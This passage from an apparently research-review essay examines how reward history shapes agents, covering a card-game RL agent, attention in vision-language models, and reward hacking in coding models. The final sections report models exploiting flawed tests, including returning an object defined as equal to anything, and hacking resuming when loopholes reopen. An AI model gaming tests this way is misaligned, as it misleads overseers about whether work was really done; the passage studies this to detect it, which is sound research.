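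A learner that wrongly keeps choosing path A has enough information to switch, since a planner with the same experience does switch. Past reward is therefore giving path A more priority than the evidence justifies. But this is weaker persistence than if the learner kept choosing path A after repeatedly taking it and receiving $1.

In *Temporally Extended Successor Representations*, Sargent, Barry and colleagues (2022) trained agents for 10,000 attempts on small grids, moved the reward, and trained them for another 10,000. Agents with stored values kept going to the old location for many attempts, while those with a successor representation changed their behaviour sharply over a much shorter period. We should expect this, because with a successor representation, one unrewarded visit to the old location can lower the value of every square that predicts a visit there, whereas stored values have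 to fall one square at a time.

The agent has to find the new location as well as give up the old one. In the hardest grid, agents that had not learned when to repeat a move several times in a row did not, on average, find the best route within 10,000 attempts, even if they had a successor representation. Repeating a move takes an agent further from its usual route, which makes it more likely to find a reward elsewhere.

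### Updates that can be undone

*What an RL agent relearns, retains and overlooks* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) studied a much larger agent whose environment actually changed. The agent, SpireZero, plays *Slay the Spire 2*, a commercial card game that its developers update every few weeks. The player builds a deck of cards over about 50 floors of fights, shops and other events, then must win two boss fights in a row. A game takes several hundred decisions.

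SpireZero learned entirely from its own games using PPO, with a separate copy for each of the game's characters. It wins 73% of games at the highest difficulty. On an older version of the game that researchers use to test language models, the same networks won 60% without retraining, while the best language-model agent won 35%. SpireZero has a policy and a value estimate but doesn't search ahead, so of the three learners it most resembles the one with stored values.

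SpireZero earns 1 point for winning, 0.01 for each floor climbed and 0.2 for each boss defeated at the end of an act. The developers' updates changed what cards, items and enemies do, and therefore which choices lead to a win, but they didn't change these rewards. In the two-path example, this is like swapping the routes and leaving the prizes in place. The main difference is that SpireZero plays complete games after each update, so it can make the old choice again and learn from the result.

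A random seed fixes each game, so the same network can play the same games before and after an update. Wang and colleagues also wrote switches that restored the old behaviour of single cards, items and rules, including 78 switches for the first update they studied. They could therefore measure the effect of each change separately, which is impossible for most changes to the real world.

### The card that stopped working

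The first update changed 57 cards, 69 items called relics, and 35 monsters. Without retraining, the agent that plays the Ironclad character won 10 percentage points less often, and nearly all of the drop came from a card called *Forgotten Ritual*. Playing this card used to give the player energy, which the player needs to play other cards. After the update, it gave energy only if the player had already "exhausted" another card that turn, meaning that card was removed for the rest of the fight.

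The unadapted agent regained all 10 points when Wang and colleagues restored this one card for it. The other 77 changes together made little difference. The researchers also built 12 artificial updates from random halves of the real one, and could predict the damage from each by adding up the effects of its individual changes (r = 0.98). The changes therefore acted almost independently, which makes it safer to attribute the loss to the one card.

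With further training, the agent regained its lost level within three to five hours, using about 3% of the experience that training from scratch had needed. It did so by giving up the card. Wang and colleagues then restored the card's original rule and kept training the agent:

| Stage | How often the agent took the card |
|---|---|
| Before the update | Three of every four offers |
| About 35 million decisions after the update | Half as often |
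| Soon afterwards | Never |
| Just after the card was restored | 0 of 156 offers |
| For roughly 200 million decisions after that | Still not at all |
| 400 to 500 million decisions after the restoration | About half as often as before the update |

The agent took more than ten times as long to regain half of its interest in the card as it had taken to lose half.

Despite its 156 refusals, the agent may still have had a small chance of taking the card. In most of the study's tests, it always chose its most probable option, so it would never pick a card with a 5% chance. In training, it samples from its probabilities, so it would occasionally take such a card.

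Refusing the card also seems to have hurt the agent's play very little. When Wang and colleagues returned the adapted agent to the version of the game where *Forgotten Ritual* had its original power, it played as well as an agent that had never left that version. It had apparently found other ways to win. The refusal is therefore a doubtful example of bias if we measure bias by lost reward. This may also help explain the slow return, since an agent has little to gain from relearning a card it can do without.

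### Lost priority or lack of exploration

The slow return has two main possible explanations. The network may have stopped giving the card priority, in which case it would learn slowly about the card even while playing with it. Or the agent may have tried the card too rarely to find out that it had improved.

The second explanation is familiar from research on human learning. *Adaptation as Information Restriction* (Denrell and March, 2001) called it the hot stove effect. A learner that overrates an option will keep choosing it and discover the mistake, but one that underrates an option will avoid it and stay wrong. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) shows that sampling an option less, without avoiding it entirely, is enough to bias estimates. Suppose an option's payoffs vary around an average of zero, with a standard deviation of 1. A learner samples it twice,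 then takes ten more samples if the first two average above zero but only one more if they don't. The learner then estimates the option's value by averaging all its samples. This estimate is −0.14 on average, and 59% of such learners end up with a negative one.

SpireZero rated the card low because the card really had become worse, not because of bad luck. But once the card was good again, the agent was still avoiding it based on experience that no longer applied.

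The mathematics of the learning rule suggests how slow the return should be. PPO belongs to a family called policy-gradient methods, which give every option a score and turn the scores into probabilities. In the simplest member of the family, as Mei and Osband (2026), in *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*, explain, the scores change as follows:

rate of change of an option's score = probability of choosing the option × its advantage

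The advantage is the option's average reward minus the average reward of the whole policy. An option the agent hardly ever chooses therefore gains very little, however good it is.

Suppose the agent can only take a card or skip it. At first it takes the card 75% of the time, and then the card becomes slightly worse than skipping. Later, when the chance of taking it has fallen to 1%, the card becomes better than skipping by the same amount. The push on the card's score is then about 19 times weaker than when the decline began. Solving the equation shows that the climb from 1% to 37.5% takes about 15 times as long as the fall from 75% to 37.5%. If the chance had dropped to 0.1%, the climb would take about 145 times as long.

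SpireZero's return was 11 to 14 times slower than its decline. This is close to 15 partly by luck, because PPO's updates are more complicated than this calculation, and Wang and colleagues do not report how low the card's probability fell. Still, an asymmetry of this size can occur without any loss of attention to the card. Random variation in the updates can't be relied on to restore the card's probability either. *An Alternate Policy Gradient Estimator for Softmax Policies* (Garg, Tosatto and colleagues, 2021) shows that when a policy becomes nearly certain, the usual updates shrink towards zero and so does the noise in them.

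Several of SpireZero's results also point to exploration. The agent began returning to the card after the few occasions when the game put a copy in its hand during a fight. It hadn't chosen those copies, but it could learn from playing them, and its preference for the card grew from there.

The network also still responded to *Forgotten Ritual*. Wang and colleagues collected positions from fights in which the agent held both this card and another that could activate its new version. The agent rarely wasted *Forgotten Ritual* by playing it too early, and when the researchers made the activating play for it, it often played *Forgotten Ritual* next. But it seldom made the activating play itself. AlphaDefect, an agent that another team built for the same game, behaved the same way. These tests only covered playing a card already in hand, so they can't rule out that the network had become less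 sensitive to *Forgotten Ritual* when choosing cards for the deck.

In another experiment, the researchers gave the agent the missing experience by forcing it to take every "exhaust" card it was offered in half of its training games. The policy did not learn from these forced picks directly, but it could learn from playing with the cards afterwards. The agent then began to choose exhaust cards in its other games. It started with *Stoke*, which works alone, then added *Feel No Pain*, which needs *Stoke*, and finally *Dark Embrace*, which needs both. Experience was therefore enough to make the agent choose cards that it otherwise neglected. The researchers did not try this with the restored *Forgotten Ritual*, which would have been the more direct test.

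The second update provides a rough comparison with cards the agent had never favoured. It rebalanced 40 cards belonging to a character called the Fool, whose win rate fell from 55% to 21%. After 300 million further decisions, the agent had regained only 10 of the 34 lost percentage points. It had dropped several weakened cards but, as before the update, it almost never took eight of the 12 strengthened cards. The agent can therefore neglect a card for hundreds of millions of decisions without having first favoured and then abandoned it.

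Lack of exploration is the better-supported explanation, but lost priority could have made the problem worse, because each can worsen the other. *The Attentional Learning Trap and How to Avoid It* (Rich and Gureckis, 2015) simulated a learner that decides whether to approach objects with four features. The learner lost 5 points for approaching an object that had both of the first two features and earned 1 point for approaching any other object. It could adjust how much it attended to each feature, and it received feedback only on the objects it approached.

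The model often came to attend to only one of the two relevant features and avoid every object that had it, including harmless ones. Because it avoided them, it never got the feedback that would have corrected its mistake. This lasting bias disappeared when Rich and Gureckis switched off attention learning. It also disappeared when they kept attention learning but gave the same amount of feedback on randomly chosen objects. In this model, neither narrow attention nor selective feedback alone was enough to cause the bias.

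They found signs of the same trap in 101 people who had to decide which varieties of cartoon bee were safe to collect honey from. In a final test, people who had received feedback only on the hives they tried chose correctly 71.5% of the time, compared with 81.5% for those who had received it on every hive. The first group also stuck more closely to rules based on a single feature.

This complicates the forced-card experiment, because extra experience can remove a bias that attention helped to cause. Wang and colleagues did not measure how much attention the network gave to *Forgotten Ritual* before, during and after its return. To separate the explanations, they could force both the adapted agent and an agent that had never encountered the card to take it in half of their games. If both learned to choose it equally fast, lack of exploration would be a sufficient explanation. If the adapted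 agent learned more slowly despite the same experience, it would have a lasting bias against the card.

### A frozen agent and a learning agent

The frozen agent kept its old policy, which relied on *Forgotten Ritual*, and would have kept losing those 10 points however many games it played. The learning agent made the opposite mistake and stopped using the card so completely that it didn't start using it again when the original rules returned.

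An agent that still chooses a formerly rewarded feature keeps producing the evidence that will correct its preference, while an agent that has learned to avoid a feature produces almost no evidence that would correct the avoidance. We should therefore expect unjustified avoidance to outlast unjustified attraction in agents that continue to learn from their own choices. *Forgotten Ritual* is only one card in one agent's training, but the learning rule gives a general reason to expect the same elsewhere. A test that only stops rewarding red and waits for the agent to lose interest would miss the longer-lasting effect, so the tester should also start rewarding red again and record how long the agent takes to return to it.

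A preference can also persist because the network has lost much of its ability to learn anything new. Wang and colleagues trained an early version of SpireZero with learning steps that changed the policy 30 to 40 times as much as their later ones, and it became far worse than an untrained network at learning new targets. Nearly half of its units became almost inactive, and its attention weights became concentrated on a few input tokens.

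The collapse of attention onto those few tokens came with a general failure to learn, and the study does not report whether the tokens had any special connection with reward, so the attention weights alone are weak evidence of a bias towards whatever the tokens represented. The later agents, trained with small steps, showed none of these problems after billions of decisions. One that had already trained on 3.5 billion decisions adapted to the first update as quickly as a fresh copy, so a general loss of learning ability is unlikely to explain why *Forgotten Ritual* took so long to return. Before attributing an agent's persistence to its reward history, a tester should check that the agent can still learn something unrelated at a normal speed.

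## Vision-language and language models after reinforcement learning

Most of the agents in the earlier cases began with random weights, so their priorities came almost entirely from training that the experimenters controlled. Language models learn from enormous amounts of text, and often pictures, before reward training begins. Researchers compare copies of the same model saved before, during and after reward training to find out what the rewards changed.

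### Relative attention per token

A vision-language model takes pictures and text as input and produces text. Its vision encoder turns each picture into tokens, often several hundred, and its language layers process them together with the tokens of the text. A picture can therefore collect a lot of attention in total while each of its tokens receives very little. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing but Not Believing*, allow for this by measuring relative attention per token:

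relative attention = average attention weight per token of one type ÷ average attention weight per token over the whole input

Suppose an input has 80 image tokens and 20 text tokens, and the image tokens receive 40% of the attention. The average over all 100 tokens is 1%. Each image token receives 0.5% on average, so its relative attention is 0.5, while each text token receives 3%, so its relative attention is 3. Liu and colleagues found that image tokens received less attention than text tokens, but that the deeper language layers attended more to the image than the early ones did.

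### Four games and a small model

Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *RL Teaches VLMs Where to Attend but Not How to Perceive*, tracked this measure while training Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small open model, on four games: FrozenLake (crossing a grid without falling into holes), EzPoints (combining two cards to make 12), Sokoban (a box-pushing puzzle) and a search for objects in a simulated home. The model attempted each game set-up eight times, and training made the actions in its better attempts more likely. After 150 training steps, its success rate rose from 2% to 81% in EzPoints, from 16% to 78% in FrozenLake and from 13% to 80% in Sokoban.

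The researchers also asked the model simple questions about pictures from the games, such as how many holes a map had. The rewards never depended on answering such questions, yet accuracy rose in all four games, by up to about 11 percentage points. Copies trained to imitate 2,400 expert games in each environment did not improve.

To find out where the improvement came from, Zhang and colleagues trained probes on 11 checkpoints (saved copies of the model), one from before the reward training and ten from during it. Each probe predicted the answer to the question about the picture from the activations at one point in the network. In FrozenLake, the accuracy of probes on the vision encoder stayed between 66% and 69% throughout, while that of probes on layer 17 of the 36 language layers rose from 81% to 92%. In Sokoban, accuracy stayed between 21% and 24% for the encoder and rose from 48% to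 64% for layer 17.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a flat result doesn't show that the encoder stayed the same. It also doesn't show how much information the encoder passed on, because information can be present in the activations without being easy for a probe to extract. The language layers receive the picture only through the encoder, yet even before reward training, the probe on layer 17 did much better than the probe on the encoder.

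The untrained model also left much of the extractable information unused. It gave the right number of holes for only 29% of the FrozenLake pictures, while the probe on layer 17 did so for 81%.

The attention weights moved slightly in the expected direction. Zhang and colleagues report that relative attention to image tokens rose from 0.3397 to 0.3578 and relative attention to text tokens fell from 2.6979 to 2.6600, though they don't tie these figures to a particular game. If every token was either image or text, then about 72% were image tokens, and their combined share of attention rose from about 24% to 26%. Image attention rose in every game, which makes chance a less likely explanation. But Zhang and colleagues report attention only for the reward-trained copies and not for those that imitated experts, so practice with the images might have produced the same shift without any reward.

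### Adding attention by hand

To test whether attention to the picture affects the answers, Zhang and colleagues increased it in the model that had received no reward training. Before a layer computes its attention weights, it gives every token a score, and a token's weight is proportional to e raised to that score. The researchers added a fixed number, λ, to the scores of all image tokens in the second half of the language layers. If the image tokens previously had a share *s* of the attention, their new share is:

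new share = *s* × e^λ ÷ (*s* × e^λ + 1 − *s*)

Attention shifts from the text to the image tokens, but the image tokens' attention weights relative to one another stay the same. The model's parameters do not change.

| Game | Question about the picture | No bias | Bias towards image | Bias towards text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake | How many holes are there? | 28.9% | 33.9% | 23.3% |
| EzPoints | What is the value of the circled card? | 82.2% | 83.3% | 77.8% |
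| Sokoban | How many boxes are there? | 25.0% | 27.9% | 24.3% |
| Navigation | Which object is straight ahead? | 78.8% | 80.5% | 78.8% |

The largest gain, 5 points in FrozenLake, is less than half the largest gain from reward training. The other gains are between 1 and 3 points. The test sets for the first three games had 180, 180 and 140 pictures, so the bias produced nine, two and four extra correct answers. The evidence from any one game is weak, but the effect was positive in all four, and a bias towards text never improved the answers.

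The bias also seems to have been stronger than the shift it was meant to imitate. By the formula, the smallest bias Zhang and colleagues tried, 0.25, would raise the image's share of attention from 24% to about 29%, while reward training raised it only to about 26%. This comparison is rough because the bias acted in half of the layers, but another of their experiments also suggests that the bias was stronger. When they let training choose the size of the bias, relative attention to the image in Sokoban rose from 0.411 to 0.632, more than ten times the rise they report from reward training. The intervention shows that extra attention to the image can improve answers, but not that a shift as small as the one from reward training would.

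Adding a fixed bias also helped models that had already received reward training, raising their accuracy in FrozenLake by another 4 to 8 points. Reward training had therefore left their attention to the picture below the best level for these questions. Extra attention doesn't meet the definition of a reward-history bias if it still improves the answers.

### The same shift under other training recipes

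*What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) found a similar shift in three publicly available families of models, each with its own training recipe. All three had learned from worked examples before their reward training, so the study could compare the models before and after the reward training alone. After it, the models attended more to the picture in their middle and later layers while writing out their reasoning. Attention in the early layers barely changed.

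The models' use of pictures did not increase to match their attention to them. Li, Li and Zhou counted a question towards a model's vision score only if the model answered it correctly with the picture and incorrectly with a black image instead. During reward training, this score fell from 47 to 42 in one model family and from 40 to 35 in another, and rose from 44 to 50 in the third. The score is flawed because a model that gets better at guessing without the picture loses points even if its vision is unchanged. Still, greater attention to pictures was clearly not enough to raise the score.

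The researchers then built hybrid models that combined the early layers from before reward training with the middle and later layers from after it. In all three families, the hybrids kept some improvement in reasoning and in a test of whether the model reached the right answer from both a picture and a written description of it. Another experiment gave less support to the idea that the later layers are essential. When the researchers kept the last third of the layers fixed during reward training, the score on the picture-and-description test still rose from 21 to 27, compared with 29 under ordinary training.

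Rewards can also act on attention weights directly. Ordinary reward training changes attention only as a by-product of making better answers more likely. *Reinforced Attention Learning* (Li, Qu and colleagues, 2026) adds a training term that moves the last layer's attention weights towards the pattern that accompanied a well-rewarded answer and away from the pattern that accompanied a poorly rewarded one. Models trained this way outperformed models given ordinary reward training on all eight image benchmarks and six of seven video benchmarks. On questions blind people asked about their own photographs, the score rose from 67.9 to 71.7.

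### Whether attention weights reveal what a model uses

All these comparisons rely on attention weights, which can differ from a token's influence on the output. In *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) measured this difference in ten models that had to name the main object in a picture. They repeatedly cut off groups of attention heads from the picture, then fitted a linear model to predict the strength of the correct answer based on which heads were still connected. Each head's coefficient estimates its contribution.

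An attention head's contribution did not correlate significantly with the attention it gave to the image. In one group of models, the early heads attended strongly to the image but contributed little. Attention weights were a better guide to which image tokens mattered, with a correlation of 0.70 in LLaVA-1.5-7B, but that leaves about half of the variation unexplained.

Some of the tokens that mattered were in the background. *Where To Look?* (S, Bhatt and Singh, 2026) likewise found that the image tokens with the strongest effect on an answer often lay outside the region the question was about. This is a problem for measuring attention to a rewarded object. If a model has stored information about a red ball in tokens from the wall behind it, the attention weights on the ball will understate how much the model relies on the ball.

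Conversely, Liu and colleagues found that the model's deeper layers concentrated on the right part of the picture even when its answer was wrong. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) describes the same pattern for pictures with an unexpected detail, such as an animal with three legs. The model attended to the altered part, but memorised knowledge of ordinary animals still strongly influenced its answers.

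Blocking attention to part of the input is a better test than reading the weights, but *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026) notes that it shows only how much performance drops without a connection, not whether the model normally uses it. The alternative is to replace the activations for one picture with those from another, much as Mini and colleagues did with the cheese in their maze network. For a reward-history test, the two pictures could differ only in whether the ball is red. If swapping the activations changed the model's choice, this would show that the model uses the colour, wherever in the picture's activations that information is stored.

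### Internal features that reward training strengthens

Interpretability researchers also call a pattern in a network's activations a "feature", which this section calls an internal feature. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, looked for internal features that explain why reward training on mathematics can improve answers in other subjects. They trained two language models, Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen2.5-7B, on 47,000 mathematics problems and rewarded only correct final answers. Accuracy on a test of common sense rose from 20% to 51% in the smaller model but fell slightly in the larger one.

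The activations of two separately trained models are hard to compare directly. Shi and colleagues used a sparse crosscoder, a network that learns a shared list of internal features and reconstructs both models' activations from a few of them at a time. Most features contributed about equally to the models before and after reward training. Training on worked solutions to the same problems produced many more features that belonged almost entirely to one model. Reward training therefore seems mainly to have changed how strongly the models used features they already had.

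The researchers then selected questions that the model got right after reward training and wrong before it. For each internal feature, they calculated:

score = average over these questions of (activation after reward training − activation before it)

They kept the features that scored highly in all five subjects they tested, which left 50 in the smaller model and 16 in the larger one. Setting these features to zero in the reward-trained models made those models fail on 14% to 46% of the selected questions. Setting them to a high fixed value in the original models made those models succeed on 13% to 56%. Two tests not used to choose the features gave similar results.

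These numbers are less impressive than they look because Shi and colleagues used only questions that the reward-trained model had answered correctly and the original model had answered wrongly. Any disturbance could therefore only lower the reward-trained model's score and raise the original model's. One of the tests offers four possible answers, so random guessing would get 25% right; strengthening the features gave 36% in the smaller model and 13% in the larger one. Shi and colleagues report no comparison with the same number of randomly chosen features, which would show how much of the effect was specific to the ones they selected.

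Even with that control, the experiment would not test for a reward-history bias, because the selected features helped the model answer correctly and nobody changed what counted as a correct answer.

### Predicting when a model will exploit a flawed reward

Coding tasks offer a clearer example of reward creating a priority that the designers do not want. A model earns reward when its program passes a set of tests. If the tests have a loophole, the model may learn to pass them without solving the problem, which is called reward hacking. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) compared two reward histories using a benchmark whose tests conflict with the task. Two models hacked in 52% and 13% of cases after training that rewarded hacking, and in 0.5% and 6.4% of cases, respectively, after ordinary reward training on coding. Practice at coding therefore can't explain most of the hacking, at least in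 the first model.

Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, looked for signs of hacking before it became common. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct on about 3,200 programming problems whose incomplete tests had three loopholes. For example, a program could return an object defined as equal to anything, which would pass every comparison with the right answer. They counted a program as a hack if it passed at least 80% of these flawed tests but less than 10% of a complete set, which the model was not trained on.

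Beigi and colleagues' measure, PRIME, covers three abilities: judging whether a program really solves the problem, predicting whether the flawed tests will accept it, and explaining the loophole that lets a wrong program pass. They showed each checkpoint the same set of hacks and, for each hack, asked one question about each ability. Two other language models graded the answers from 0 to 5. The PRIME score is the share of hacks for which all three answers scored at least 4. Beigi and colleagues call the questions "direct probes", but unlike ordinary probes, the questions do not read the network's activations.

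The PRIME score passed 0.35 at about step 124, and hacking reached 25% of programs about 40 steps later. The 40-step lead depends partly on these two thresholds, so comparing checkpoints is more informative. Among checkpoints with hacking rates below 5%, the rate 20 steps later was 5% for those with low PRIME scores and 37% for those with high scores.

That comparison holds the current rate of hacking fixed, but not the number of training steps. Scores and hacking both rise during training, so a high score may partly reflect a later checkpoint. But training time alone doesn't produce high scores or frequent hacking. After the same amount of training, a model with 1.5 billion weights had a PRIME score of 0.10 and hacked 8% of the time, while the main model, with 14 billion, scored 0.78 and hacked 65% of the time. The score doesn't determine the rate of hacking on its own either, because a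 version of Llama 3 had the highest score of the models compared, 0.82, but hacked only 48% of the time.

Beigi and colleagues also found directions in the model's activations that corresponded to the three abilities. Removing all three lowered the hacking rate by 26 percentage points and reduced ordinary coding accuracy only slightly, from 0.61 to 0.59. It also made the model write more programs that failed even the flawed tests, so the directions affect how the model responds to tests in general, not just its hacking.

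### After the loophole stops paying

Beigi and colleagues then changed the reward, which the other experiments in this section did not do. At step 180, when the model was hacking 40% of the time, they made copies of it and continued training each copy under a different reward rule, without telling the copies about the change.

In three copies, the researchers closed two of the loopholes and left one open. Sixty steps later, 85% to 91% of each copy's hacks used the loophole that still earned reward. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) describes a related problem in models trained on human preferences, where removing one unwanted feature from the reward can redirect training towards others correlated with it. A tester who measured only the feature that no longer earned reward might conclude that the problem had gone away.

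Another copy earned reward only for passing the complete tests. Its hacking rate fell from 40% to 6% within 20 steps and then to 3%, but its PRIME score stayed at about 0.73. After 80 steps, the researchers brought back the flawed tests, and within 22 steps the copy was again hacking 25% of the time. The original model had taken 164 steps to reach that level.

Whether this counts as a reward-history bias depends on what persisted. The behaviour almost disappeared once it was no longer rewarded, so little bias remained in what the model did. The PRIME questions present the model with a finished hack and ask whether the hack could pass a limited test. They measure whether the model can recognise a loophole, not whether it is inclined to use one, and a model can still recognise loopholes after it has stopped exploiting them.

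The fast return is better evidence of a lasting effect, but the comparison with 164 steps exaggerates the effect because the original model also had to learn to do well on these problems in those steps. A fairer control would train a model on the complete tests for the same total of 260 steps, then introduce the flawed ones. If that model took much longer than 22 steps to start hacking, the earlier rewards for hacking would probably explain the fast return.

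The current reward also matters. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) describes models that returned to hacking after a period of solving problems honestly. They returned to it sooner when the researchers limited how many correct solutions could contribute to each training update. A quick return to a loophole may therefore occur because honest solutions bring little reward, regardless of the model's history.

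Hacking also returned faster than it had faded, whereas SpireZero took more than ten times as long to return to the card *Forgotten Ritual* as to abandon it. The likely reason is that hacking continued at a rate of 3%, so training still regularly produced hacks that could earn reward as soon as the flawed tests came back. SpireZero, by contrast, had almost stopped taking its card.

Another copy received random rewards. Its PRIME score fell from 0.74 to about 0.15 in 70 steps, so the ability was not permanent. The drop alone doesn't show whether the model forgot about loopholes or random rewards damaged its abilities more generally.

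### Making the picture useless

Beigi and colleagues studied a loophole in a set of tests, which a model does not perceive the way it perceives a colour or a picture, and they did not measure attention. Zhang and colleagues measured attention, but only on tasks where the picture was useful. Combining the two designs would be fairly simple, because FrozenLake can also present its map as text symbols.

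An experimenter could take a model that has learned the game from pictures and continue its training with a correct text map next to a misleading picture of a different map. A control model would first learn the game equally well from text maps, with a blank picture, and then train under the same new conditions. If the first model kept following the picture for longer and so fell into more holes, its history with pictures would be the likely cause. A third model could practise imitating expert moves from the same pictures without any reward, to separate the effect of reward from that of practice. The experimenter could also use attention weights to check whether the first model's extra attention to the picture faded at the same rate as its mistakes.
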